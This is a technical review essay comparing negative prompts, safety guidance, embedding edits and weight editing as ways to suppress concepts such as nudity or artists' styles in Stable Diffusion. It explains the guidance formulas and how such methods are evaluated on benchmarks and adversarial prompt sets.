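# Negative prompts, guided sampling and filters as baselines for concept erasure in image diffusion models

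## How text-to-image models are steered, and how removal of a concept is measured

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a written description, the prompt, by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Most research on controlling such models uses Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Stable Diffusion learned from more than two billion captioned images from the web, and it can produce many kinds of images that its developers don't want it to produce.

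Developers have several ways to stop a text-to-image model from producing a chosen concept, such as nudity or one painter's style. Concept erasure, or weight editing, changes the trained model's weights. Inference-time controls leave the weights unchanged and act while the model generates an image. The most common is a negative prompt, which is text that names what to avoid. A filter is a classifier that blocks a prompt before generation or an image after it. Erasure takes the most work of these methods, so we need to know what advantages it has over the others.

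### From noise to an image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means that it works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce computation, since most of the information in a photograph is fine detail that viewers barely perceive, and a model that works directly on pixels uses much of its computation on that detail. An encoder compresses the image into a latent, and a decoder turns a finished latent back into a picture. By the figures in the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that published the first versions, a 512 by 512 colour image (786,432 numbers) shrinks to a latent of 64 by 64 by 4 (16,384 numbers). A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers called an embedding, and a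 U-Net does the denoising.

The U-Net is trained to predict noise. At each step, the training program mixes random noise into the latent of a real image and gives the network the mixture, the noise level and the caption's embedding. The network outputs an estimate of the noise, called the noise prediction, and the loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the noise that was added. Every steering method that works during sampling does some kind of arithmetic on the noise prediction.

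Predicting the noise also gives a prediction of the picture, because the proportions in which the two are mixed are known. Suppose one number in the latent is 2, its noise is 1, and the mixture is 0.8 times the latent number plus 0.6 times the noise, which makes 2.2. A network that predicts the noise correctly recovers (2.2 − 0.6 × 1) / 0.8 = 2. If it predicts 0.5 instead, the result is 2.375, a slightly different picture. The image can therefore be changed by altering the noise prediction, without changing the model's weights.

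A single guess from pure noise would be poor, which is why sampling, the process of generating an image, goes in small steps. Hugging Face's *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers*, a tutorial from a company that hosts open models, spells out the loop for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

1. The text encoder makes an embedding of the prompt, and another of an empty prompt.
2. A random number generator fills a latent with noise. Its starting value, the seed, determines which noise.
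3. The U-Net predicts the noise in the latent twice, once with each embedding.
4. A formula combines the two predictions into one.
5. A scheduler, a fixed rule with no trained weights, uses the result to compute a slightly less noisy latent.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, 25 times in the tutorial, and the decoder turns the last latent into a picture.

The prompt influences every denoising step through cross-attention layers, where each patch of the latent takes in information from each word of the prompt in proportion to how well that word matches the patch.

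### Classifier-free guidance

The formula in step 4 is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. It amplifies the difference between the model's prediction with the prompt and its prediction without one. The noise prediction for an empty prompt is the unconditional prediction, and with *s* for the guidance scale the rule is:

guided prediction = unconditional prediction + *s* × (prompt prediction − unconditional prediction)

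If the unconditional prediction for one number in the latent is 0, the prompt prediction is 1 and the scale is the usual 7.5, the guided prediction is 0 + 7.5 × (1 − 0) = 7.5. This is 7.5 times as far from the unconditional prediction as the prompt prediction is. A scale of 1 would give the prompt prediction, and a scale of 0 would give the unconditional prediction, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

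The scale multiplies only the difference between the two predictions. If the unconditional prediction were 0.9, the same prompt prediction of 1 would give 0.9 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.65. When the predictions nearly agree, there is little to amplify, which becomes important when one of them represents an unwanted concept.

The original paper gives the rule in an equivalent form, (1 + *w*) times the prompt prediction minus *w* times the unconditional one, so a scale of 7.5 corresponds to *w* = 6.5. One network can make both predictions because its trainers sometimes withhold the caption. CompVis did so 10 percent of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

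Ho and Salimans describe guidance as trading diversity for quality. In a toy example with three clusters of points, one for each class, they showed that stronger guidance pushed each class's samples away from the other two classes and squeezed them into a smaller area. Inference-time controls such as negative prompts use this repulsion. A negative prompt replaces the unconditional prediction with the prediction for an unwanted concept, so sampling moves away from that concept.

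### What developers want gone

Part of the problem with nudity is that Stable Diffusion generates it even when users don't ask for it. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) gave the model the prompt "[country] body" for 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35 percent of the images showed nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75 percent. This happens because the model was trained on LAION-5B, which contains adult material. In the model card, the developers describe the model as unfit for use in products without further safety mechanisms.

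Artists object that a prompt such as "art in the style of" a named illustrator produces passable imitations. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, cite the lawsuit that Sarah Andersen and other artists filed against the makers of Stable Diffusion in January 2023. Real people may also be impersonated without their consent, which the model card lists as a misuse. Some erasure requests cover both a likeness and a style. For example, *MACE* (2024), which presents a method for erasing many concepts at once, removed Bill Clinton's likeness and the artist Brent Heighton's style from a single model.

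The practical case for removing objects is weaker. Schramowski and colleagues list weapons among their unsafe concepts, but researchers tend to erase objects such as golf balls and garbage trucks, which a classifier can easily detect.

Retraining on cleaned data only partly solves these problems, and it takes a lot of computation. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours of processor time, according to its model card. Gandikota and colleagues ran the same 4,703 risky prompts through two versions of the model. The original produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, still produced 417.

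### Baselines, and who is at the keyboard

A baseline is a method that a new one is compared with. The usual first choice is the unmodified model, but it is easy to beat. Suppose it produces 80 nude images in 100, a weight-edited model produces 10, and the unmodified model with a negative prompt produces 12. The edit is a large improvement on the unmodified model, but it prevents only two more nude images per 100 than the negative prompt does, which may not justify the extra work or any damage to the model's other outputs. A method that takes a lot of work should therefore be compared with the simplest one that does the same job. Gandikota and colleagues compared their method, which takes 1,000 training steps for each concept, with a negative prompt, which takes a line of text, and with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which adds a separate push away from unsafe concepts during sampling.

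Whether two methods serve the same purpose depends on what access the user has to the model. A prompt-only user can send text to a hosted model but cannot inspect or change its internals. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker with this level of access who can try any prompt and any seed. An inference-time control is as secure from tampering by such a user as edited weights are, because the operator runs both.

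Someone who has the model file can inspect, run or retrain the model, and can defeat a negative prompt by leaving it out. The filter that came with Stable Diffusion was no harder to defeat. Gandikota and colleagues cite an online tutorial from August 2022 on removing it "in 5 seconds". The argument for weight editing is strongest here, because the concept is supposed to be missing from the file itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) calls access to a model's internals rare in practice. That is fair for hosted services but hard to reconcile with Stable Diffusion, where the download page for the oldest checkpoint alone showed about 69,000 downloads in a month.

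### Measuring what is left

The standard prompt set for testing unsafe content is I2P, short for Inappropriate Image Prompts. Schramowski and colleagues took 26 keywords under seven headings, from hate to illegal activity, and searched Lexica, a site that stores users' Stable Diffusion images with their prompts. They kept the prompts from up to 250 top results per keyword and had 4,703 after removing duplicates. The search matched images rather than wording, so most of the prompts look innocent; an automatic toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5 percent. I2P is therefore a good test of whether a model produces unsafe images by accident, but it can miss failures that occur when someone writes a prompt to beat the defence.

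Software usually judges the thousands of images that result. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score, and the researcher decides which parts count and how high the score must be. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. On most of their test sets, Jain and colleagues also counted buttocks and the breasts of either sex, at a confidence above 0.45, so the same image can count as nudity in one study but not in the other. Counting body parts also misses context, such as whether a nude image is pornography or an oil painting.

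Q16 detects a wider range of inappropriate content than NudeNet. It is named after a question about offensive content in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) describes how its makers used a collection of moral judgements to adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On I2P, Schramowski and colleagues called an image inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it, and 39 percent of the images from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 met that definition. Q16 can fail to distinguish a faint trace of violence from a gory scene, and it flags some harmless pictures.

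The usual test for erasing objects uses Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet photo collection. Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images of each class with the prompt "an image of a [class name]" and used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to identify the main object. Accuracy should drop sharply for the erased class and hold steady for the other nine. Before erasure, the classifier recognised 99.6 percent of the French horns but only 15.6 percent of the cassette players, so a low score for cassette players afterwards proves little. The test can also miss an object that still appears in the images but looks too odd for the classifier to recognise.

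Researchers similarly test the erasure of likenesses with the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a 2019 face classifier still cited in *GRACE*, an erasure paper from September 2026. *RealEra* (2024) explains that the detector's accuracy should be low on the people erased and high on the people kept. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes a typical set-up of 50 celebrities to erase and 100 to preserve. The 50 come from a list of 200 whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws well enough for the detector to identify them more than 99 percent of the time. This test does not cover private individuals, who perhaps have the best claim to removal.

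Style has no comparable detector, and researchers often ask people to judge it. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 participants five real works by an artist and a sixth image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Genuine works averaged 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, and works by similar human artists 3.16. With so few participants, and with even genuine works scoring well below 5, human ratings can miss all but large differences between methods. Jain and colleagues used 23 participants for one comparison and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for the rest of the style judging.

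The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts whose image a detector judges to contain the concept, so a lower rate means a better defence. Kim and Qi call the same fraction on ordinary prompts the "erasure success rate", although a lower number means better erasure there too. The three nudity sets from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that needs no access to the model, hold 95 prompts each, so one image moves the score by about one percentage point. The set from the MMA-Diffusion attack has 1,000 prompts. A fixed set doesn't test adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test, so a defence that scores zero may still fail on other prompts.

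### Measuring what else has changed

A model that produced only grey squares would pass every test of removal, so studies also generate images for harmless captions, usually from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. FID measures how closely the generated images as a group resemble real ones (lower is better), but it can miss serious damage to a subject that few captions mention. CLIP score measures how well each image matches its prompt (higher is better), but an ugly picture that contains the right things can still score well. Schramowski and colleagues point out that neither measure necessarily agrees with what people prefer. COCO contains no nudity, so Gandikota and colleagues suspect that erasing nudity may even improve a model's FID.

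FID and CLIP scores can be compared only within a study, using the same captions and settings. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gandikota and colleagues reported an FID of 14.50 and a CLIP score of 0.159 from 30,000 images. Jain and colleagues later reported 16.71 and 0.304 from 10,000 images. A method with an FID of 16 would appear to reduce image quality if compared with the first FID, but not if compared with the second.

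## The case for steering during sampling: negative prompts and safety guidance

The case for leaving the weights alone is mostly practical. An operator who wants a hosted model to stop imitating a painter adds the painter's name to a line of text, and the change takes effect with the next image. Deleting the name undoes it. Jain and colleagues point out that weight edits usually need a set of prompts or images for each concept, can damage unrelated concepts, and are hard to reverse in a deployed model. An operator can keep a copy of the original weights, but restoring one of ten erased concepts may still mean redoing the edit for the other nine.

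A list that anyone can edit also helps because people disagree about what a model should suppress. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) notes that some people with post-traumatic stress disorder may find pictures of skyscrapers or the deep sea distressing. Schramowski and colleagues contrast the needs of a professional artist with those of a four-year-old. A control that acts during sampling can serve all of these people with one set of weights and a different list for each person.

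Saving training time is a weaker argument for steering during sampling than it used to be. Yoon and colleagues timed the removal of nudity and found that the fine-tuning method of Gandikota and colleagues took about 4,500 seconds, while Unified Concept Editing, which computes new weights directly from a formula, took about one second.

Schramowski and colleagues also argue that guidance can steer a model away from violence only if the model has learned what violence looks like, so they advise against removing all offensive material from the training data. The drawback is that the concept stays in the weights. They concede that someone could reverse the direction of their safety guidance and get a model that produces mainly inappropriate images.

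### The negative-prompt formula

With a negative prompt, the noise prediction for the unwanted text (the negative prediction) takes the place of the unconditional prediction in classifier-free guidance:

guided prediction = negative prediction + *s* × (prompt prediction − negative prediction)

At the usual scale of 7.5, this equals 7.5 times the prompt prediction minus 6.5 times the negative prediction. The formula therefore multiplies anything found only in the prompt prediction by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times anything found only in the negative prediction. Its main weakness is that anything found in both keeps its ordinary strength, since 7.5 − 6.5 = 1.

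A negative prompt can be short. Jain and colleagues used eight terms to suppress nudity, including "naked", "topless" and "buttocks", and only "violence, blood" to suppress violence. However, *Training-Free Safe Denoisers* (2025) objects that text-based methods need experts to refine negative prompts by trial and error, and that the results may not generalise.

### Why "do not draw X" fails

Putting the exclusion in the prompt itself is simpler but rarely works. For example, when prompted for a nineteenth-century gentleman "without a mustache", Stable Diffusion almost always generates a man with one (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024, *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*).

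Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, investigated why telling a model to forget a concept doesn't work. Their prompts combined an instruction to forget a concept, such as Vincent van Gogh, with a request for a picture of it. They first examined the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, measuring the cosine similarity between the embedding of each prompt and that of a plain description of the concept. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Over ten concepts, the instruction to forget lowered the similarity by only 0.045 on average. Deleting the concept's name lowered it by 0.241, while deleting words such as "forget" changed it by 0.027. The embedding thus depends far more on the concept named in the prompt than on the instruction to forget it.

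The same pattern continued during sampling. The instruction words received some cross-attention, but the concept name's share fell by only about 0.004. The finished images matched the concept as closely as before.

These prompts are arguably contradictory, since they request the concept that the model is supposed to forget. Zhang and colleagues also tried avoiding the contradiction by asking for an image that doesn't rely on anything associated with van Gogh, but the examples they show still have his style. They tested few concepts and warn that models with a different kind of text encoder may behave differently.

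A negative prompt avoids the problem because its text only has to name the concept, which the CLIP encoder handles well. The negation comes from the minus sign in the formula.

### When a negative prompt takes effect

*Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced the effect of negative prompts through 30 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 2, using the cross-attention layers to see which part of the image each word influenced. When "glasses" was in the ordinary prompt for an image of a woman, its influence settled on her head within the first four steps, but when it was in the negative prompt, it didn't reach the right place until step eight.

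The formula explains the delay, because the U-Net computes the two predictions separately and combines them only by subtraction. A negative prompt for glasses therefore has no target until the ordinary prompt has produced a face. Over ten pairs of prompts, the influence of nouns peaked around step 5, while that of adjectives such as "rusty" levelled off around step 10, when there was an object for them to describe. If the negative prediction then contains a potted plant in the same spot where the prompt prediction is forming one, the subtraction cancels it out. In the failed cases that Ban and colleagues examined, attention reached the right spot only after the object was nearly complete.

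A negative prompt that acts only at the start of sampling can even add the object it is meant to remove. In one example, the model drew no glasses without a negative prompt, but drew them when "glasses" was the negative prompt for the first three steps only. Ban and colleagues think that subtracting an object's outline from a blank background still leaves an outline, which the model's own predictions then tend to complete. Noise predictions at neighbouring steps are almost identical for most of the process, so this tendency persists after the negative prompt is removed. Their measurements on five pairs of prompts support this account.

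They also looked for the best time to apply the negative prompt. It needed about ten steps to remove an object if it began at the first step, but only about four if it began at the sixth. Starting after step 11 was too late. They chose steps 5 to 15 and tested this window on 1,000 prompts from each of six caption collections. OpenAI's GPT-4V, used to judge the images, found the object gone in 54 percent of cases with this window and in 63 percent when the negative prompt acted throughout. (The caption of their results table swaps these two columns, as the ratio printed beside them shows.) But GPT-4V rated the image from the shorter window closer to the original in about 83 percent of comparisons.

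For safety, removing the concept matters more than preserving the original image, which favours using the negative prompt throughout sampling. But measured with GPT-4V, the negative prompt still failed to remove more than a third of these everyday objects, even though nobody was trying to defeat it.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues designed SLD to alter less of the image than a negative prompt does. It keeps the unconditional prediction in its usual place and adds a third noise prediction, for a text that lists unsafe content in general. The list has 20 terms, from "hate" to "cruelty", and an operator can edit it. With μ for a factor that switches the push on or off, the rule is:

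guided prediction = unconditional prediction + *s* × (prompt prediction − unconditional prediction − safety term)

safety term = μ × (unsafe prediction − unconditional prediction) + momentum

The factor μ has a separate value for each number in the latent. SLD subtracts the unsafe prediction from the prompt prediction. If the result is at or above a threshold, μ is 0 and the number gets no new push. Otherwise, μ is the size of the difference times a safety scale, capped at 1. (The printed formula uses the max function, but the text describes this cap.) The safety scale ranges from 200 to 5,000, so even tiny differences bring μ to 1, and in practice the push is either on or off.

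Suppose, without momentum, that the unconditional prediction is 0, the unsafe prediction is 0.8, the guidance scale is 7.5 and the threshold is 0.025. If the prompt prediction is 1, it exceeds the unsafe prediction by 0.2, which is above the threshold, so there is no push and the guided prediction is 7.5. If the prompt prediction is 0.81, the difference is only 0.01, so the push applies and the guided prediction is 7.5 × (0.81 − 0.8) = 0.075. Ordinary guidance would have given 6.075.

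SLD also has a warm-up period and momentum. It doesn't steer the first steps, so that the layout of the image can form, which fits what Ban and colleagues later found about early steps. Momentum keeps a running average of recent pushes and adds a fraction of it to the next one, so a number pushed in the same direction step after step gets a stronger push. The average builds up during the warm-up, but SLD doesn't apply it until afterwards.

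Schramowski and colleagues proposed four strengths of safety guidance and tested them on I2P in 2022, generating ten images per prompt. The last column gives the share of images that the detectors flagged.

| Method | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum scale | Weight of past pushes in the average | Share flagged on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.39 |
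| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | – | 0.18 |
| SLD Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.29 |
| SLD Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| SLD Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| SLD Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

The strength setting affects what is removed as well as how much. Weak removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. For nude subjects, Medium tends to add something like a bikini, and Strong and Max add progressively more clothing, up to a dress.

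Schramowski and colleagues conclude that negative prompts reduce unsafe content less than SLD does. That is true of SLD's Strong and Max settings, but the negative prompt scored slightly better than Medium and much better than Weak. The lowest figures are hard to interpret because the team's estimate of the detectors' false positive rate is about the same as the 0.09 reported for SLD Max. Most of the images flagged at that setting may therefore be false positives, in which case the test can't measure how much unsafe content remained.

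The same team repeated its "[country] body" test with SLD Strong. The share of nude images fell from over 75 percent to 12 percent for Japan, and from 35 percent to about 9 percent on average across all 50 countries. Countries with more nude images before still tended to have more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.52.

They also object that a negative prompt always acts on the whole image, so the result differs greatly from what the user would otherwise have got. Their other objection is that using the negative prompt for safety makes it unavailable for ordinary purposes, such as keeping blur out of a photograph. This second objection is easier to meet, because an operator can compute a third prediction for the safety text and leave the user's negative prompt alone. SLD already computes three predictions, which adds some running time.

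### Guidance collapse

Negative prompts have a more serious problem when someone asks for the forbidden concept. The prompt prediction and the negative prediction converge, so the guidance away from the concept vanishes, which Jain and colleagues call guidance collapse.

The proof takes one line. Subtracting the negative prediction from both sides of the negative-prompt formula gives

guided prediction − negative prediction = *s* × (prompt prediction − negative prediction)

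The distance between the guided and negative predictions is therefore always *s* times the gap between the positive and negative predictions. Halving the gap halves this distance. If the gap is zero, the guided prediction equals the negative prediction, and the model denoises towards the concept that the operator wanted to exclude.

Their repair, unconditional anchoring, changes the starting point and keeps the difference:

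guided prediction = unconditional prediction + *s* × (prompt prediction − negative prediction)

Suppose the unconditional prediction is 0, the negative prediction is 0.8 and the scale is 7.5. If the prompt prediction is 1, the standard rule gives 0.8 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 2.3, and the anchored rule gives 0 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5. Both rules add the same 1.5, in the direction in which the prompt differs from the concept. If the prompt prediction is 0.8, it matches the negative prediction and both rules add nothing. The standard rule then gives 0.8, the prediction for the forbidden concept, while the anchored rule gives 0, the prediction with no prompt.

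Jain and colleagues present anchoring as a defence, but acknowledge that earlier work used the same formula to combine several prompts in one image. Anchoring is also closely related to SLD. If μ is 1 and there is no momentum, the unconditional predictions inside SLD's brackets cancel, leaving the anchored rule. SLD Max has such a high threshold that μ is 1 almost everywhere, so it differs from anchoring mainly in momentum and in the text that describes the concept. The two also differ slightly when the prompt and unsafe predictions match exactly, because μ falls to 0 and SLD without momentum then gives the ordinary guided prediction, which would be 6 in the example.

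To test whether collapse happens in practice, Jain and colleagues measured the gap at each denoising step for harmless prompts and for adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell. The gap fell below 1.0 with a probability of 0.39 for the adversarial prompts and 0.10 for the harmless ones. This supports the explanation, although the gap stayed above 1.0 most of the time, even under attack. By the same algebra, a plain request for nudity should also bring the prediction close to that of a negative prompt about nudity.

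Even with anchoring, any nonzero gap between the two predictions still carries some of the attacker's prompt into the image. TraSCE, the full method of Jain and colleagues, therefore adds a steering step that nudges the latent in the direction that shrinks the gap. This step deliberately pushes the predictions toward collapse, which is safe because anchoring is in place.

The nudge should have little effect on harmless prompts, so it uses the loss −exp(−gap² / 2σ²), whose gradient contains a factor, exp(−gap² / 2σ²), that shrinks quickly as the gap grows. With σ = 1, the setting for nudity, the factor is 0.88 at a gap of 0.5, 0.61 at a gap of 1 and 0.01 at a gap of 3. A squared-error loss, which lacks this factor, interfered with unrelated images. A hard cut-off, which used ordinary classifier-free guidance when the gap was above a fixed level and the anchored rule below it, gave a worse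 balance of safety and quality.

The team tested each part separately on the three Ring-A-Bell nudity sets, whose prompts are 77, 38 and 16 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The figures are attack success rates in percent, followed by FID on ordinary captions. The unmodified model's FID was 16.71.

| Rule | 77 tokens | 38 tokens | 16 tokens | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard negative prompt | 17.89 | 28.42 | 34.74 | 18.33 |
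| Standard, with steering | 10.63 | 10.63 | 13.82 | 18.45 |
| Anchored | 4.21 | 10.52 | 11.57 | 18.59 |
| Anchored, with steering | 1.05 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 17.41 |

Anchoring alone prevented more than half of the successes on every set, and it needs only one extra noise prediction per step. The steering step prevented most of the rest, but it needs a gradient at every step and makes sampling much slower.

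In one row, steering cut the success rate by more than half on two of the sets, which fits the theory badly. Under the standard rule, a smaller gap should bring the guided prediction closer to the forbidden concept, so steering should make the results worse. Perhaps steering also disrupts adversarial prompts in some other way. The test included no adaptive attacks.

### Varying the strength of the push

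Koulischer and colleagues had already criticised negative prompts on related grounds. Guidance away from a concept should be strong when the half-finished image is close to that concept and disappear when the image is far from it. Negative prompts do the opposite because they reverse the sign of ordinary guidance, which grows with distance from its target. A negative prompt can therefore alter an image that never contained the unwanted concept, and its effect can weaken when the concept is present.

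Their method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, recalculates the scale at every step from *p*, the estimated probability that the image is turning into the unwanted concept:

negative scale = base scale × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The formula follows from the goal of sampling each image in proportion to its ordinary probability times 1 − *p*, the probability that it does not show the concept. Taking the gradient of the logarithm of 1 − *p* produces the fraction. With a base scale of 1, the negative scale is about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01, 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 9 when *p* is 0.9.

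The method estimates *p* without a separate classifier. After each step, it compares the new latent with two forecasts, one made with the unwanted concept and one without. The estimate rises if the latent is closer to the forecast made with the concept and falls if it is closer to the other.

On CIFAR10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, Koulischer and colleagues removed one class at a time. When each method was strong enough to remove nearly all of the class, theirs distorted the remaining images less than negative prompting or SLD did. The evidence for text-to-image models is thin. They tried five prompts on Stable Diffusion 2, including an English breakfast with "egg" as the negative prompt. When they replaced "egg" with an unrelated phrase about a skyline, ordinary negative prompting still changed the picture, while their method hardly altered it. They didn't use a classifier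 to check that the eggs were gone, which they list as a limitation.

*Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) arrives at a similar rule for flow models, a newer relative of diffusion models. Its push away from the negative description is weak where an image is much less likely under that description than under the positive one, and it grows as the ratio of negative to positive likelihood rises.

Other methods vary the strength of negative guidance over time. *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) borrows control barrier functions from robot planning, where they keep a robot's path clear of obstacles. Kim and colleagues use the same mathematics to argue that negative guidance must be strong during a critical window early in denoising and should fall to zero outside it. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) gives the window's original setting as the first 20 percent of sampling.

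This seems to contradict Ban and colleagues, who would skip the first few steps. In a 30-step run, their window would cover steps 5 to 15, while the other would cover steps 1 to 6. Part of the disagreement comes from different goals. Ban and colleagues wanted to delete an object and keep the rest of the picture, and in their test, adding the remaining steps removed more objects. If the aim is safety, a changed layout matters little. The two teams also used different kinds of guidance, so the best window for one may not suit the other.

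### Changing the prompt's embedding instead

SAFREE, the method of Yoon and colleagues, acts on the prompt before it reaches the U-Net. It works in four stages:

1. The operator lists unsafe terms, such as "pornography". Their embeddings define a subspace, which is the set of all directions that combinations of those terms can produce.
2. SAFREE leaves out each token of the prompt in turn and measures how far the average of the others lies from that subspace. If the distance is more than 1 percent above the average for the other tokens, the missing token was pulling the prompt towards the unsafe terms, and SAFREE marks it as a trigger.
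3. It removes the unsafe directions from the embedding of each trigger but keeps the result within the range of the original prompt, so that the sentence still hangs together.
4. During sampling, it weakens some of the coarse features in the latent that the altered prompt has strengthened, to avoid smoothing away texture.

An adversarial prompt may look like gibberish, but it must still pass through the same text encoder. Because SAFREE works with embeddings, it can catch a trigger that no list of banned words would contain. Replacing triggers with blanks is simpler and let slightly fewer attacks through in one of two adversarial tests, but it reduced image quality.

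SAFREE also adjusts how many denoising steps use the altered prompt, based on how much it differs from the original. By the published formula, this number ranges only from five to seven if the original and altered embeddings point in broadly the same direction.

Another approach scores the image while it forms. Each noise prediction implies a finished image, which a safety classifier can rate at every step. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses such a score to adjust the prompt's embedding. It also describes a version that moves the latent directly towards a higher score, but this assumes that the score is exactly proportional to the probability that the image is safe. A classifier may rank images correctly without meeting that condition, and the guidance can then pull images away from the prompt.

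### Training-free methods in late 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to make the intervention more selective. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) argues that earlier methods use one description of unsafe content for too many purposes: to define what to avoid, detect it, and determine the correction and how long it lasts. This works when the unsafe element is explicit, but less well when harmful and harmless content are hard to separate. If a prompt asks for an underwear advertisement, for example, a broad correction may spoil the picture, while a narrow one may leave nudity in it.

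The proposed method is an addition to SLD or SAFREE. At each step, it compares the direction of a possible correction with the direction that preserves the rest of the prompt. It rejects the correction if the two directions overlap too much, and falls back on the underlying method if no acceptable correction remains. With this addition, the attack success rate on a Ring-A-Bell set fell from 48 to 9 percent for SLD and from 28 to 3 percent for SAFREE.

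Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, object to using a single description for a concept. "Sexual content" covers naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses, which look different and appear in different parts of an image. One embedding for all of them gives an imprecise guidance direction, so weak guidance fails to remove the sexual content and strong guidance damages other content.

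They replace the list of terms with a pack of examples that users can edit. The pack divides a concept into families, and each entry pairs an unsafe phrase and picture with a safe alternative, such as "naked body" with "clothed person". During sampling, the method first checks whether the prompt pushes the image in the same direction as the concept, and it does nothing until the match passes a threshold. It then uses cross-attention to find which regions belong to which family. The example pictures help with this step because a metaphorical prompt may produce a recognisable drug deal without containing any unsafe word. In each region, the method adds the direction of the safe alternative and subtracts that of the unsafe phrase, so it steers a naked figure towards being clothed rather than only away from nudity.

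These refinements weaken the original argument a little. A negative prompt needs one line of text, while an example pack needs phrases, pictures and safe counterparts for each family, and a threshold for each concept. However, Kil and colleagues report that packs that take very little preparation are still effective, and adding or dropping an entry still requires no training.

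## The case for changing the weights

Weight editing makes most sense when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Negative prompts, safety guidance and filters are part of the program that runs the model, so the user can switch them off, but no setting turns off an edit to the weights themselves.

Gandikota and colleagues made this argument in 2023 for their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). They write in the abstract that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", and they conclude that the edited weights are safe to distribute. In the body of the paper they write, more cautiously, that users cannot easily circumvent the erasure. This weaker claim holds if undoing the edit takes more effort than deleting a line of code. For the claim in the abstract to be true, every attack by someone with the weights must fail, including retraining, and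 they didn't try retraining an erased model to check this.

The argument doesn't apply to hosted models, where *MACE* accepts that filters and guidance are effective. Editing the weights also does little about a model that is already public, because people keep their unedited copies. Editing is most useful to a developer before a new model's first release, which is when *MACE* suggests doing it.

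Another argument for changing the weights is based on artists' rights. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that creators should be able to withdraw their work from a model at any time. Their edit takes about five minutes per concept, so a developer could grant such requests without retraining the whole model.

### Training negative guidance into the weights

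ESD starts from a formula for how likely each image should be after the edit. The more strongly the original model associates an image with the concept, the more its probability should fall:

new probability of image ∝ original probability of image / (probability of concept given image)^η

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and η is the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two images, and the probability that an image shows nudity is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The edited model should produce the second image nine times as often as the first with η = 1, and 729 times as often with η = 3.

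The formula becomes a training target in three steps:

1. Bayes' rule turns the probability of the concept given the image into the probability of the image given the concept, times the probability of the concept, divided by the probability of the image.
2. The next step is to take the logarithm and then the gradient, which is the direction of change in the image that raises the log probability fastest. The probability of the concept is the same for every image, so it drops out. This leaves: gradient for the image − η × (gradient for the image given the concept − gradient for the image).
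3. A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to this gradient, with the sign reversed. The factor is the same in every term, so noise predictions can take the place of the gradients.

The result is:

target = unconditional prediction − η × (concept prediction − unconditional prediction)

If the unconditional prediction is 0, the concept prediction is 0.8 and the strength is 1, the target is 0 − 1 × (0.8 − 0) = −0.8.

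This is the same arithmetic as a negative prompt. For the original model with an empty prompt, the concept as the negative prompt and a guidance scale of η + 1 (2 here), the negative-prompt formula gives 0.8 + 2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.8. ESD therefore trains a model to predict directly what the original model would produce with a negative prompt. This makes the baseline ESD's teacher, which is how Gandikota and colleagues describe negative guidance.

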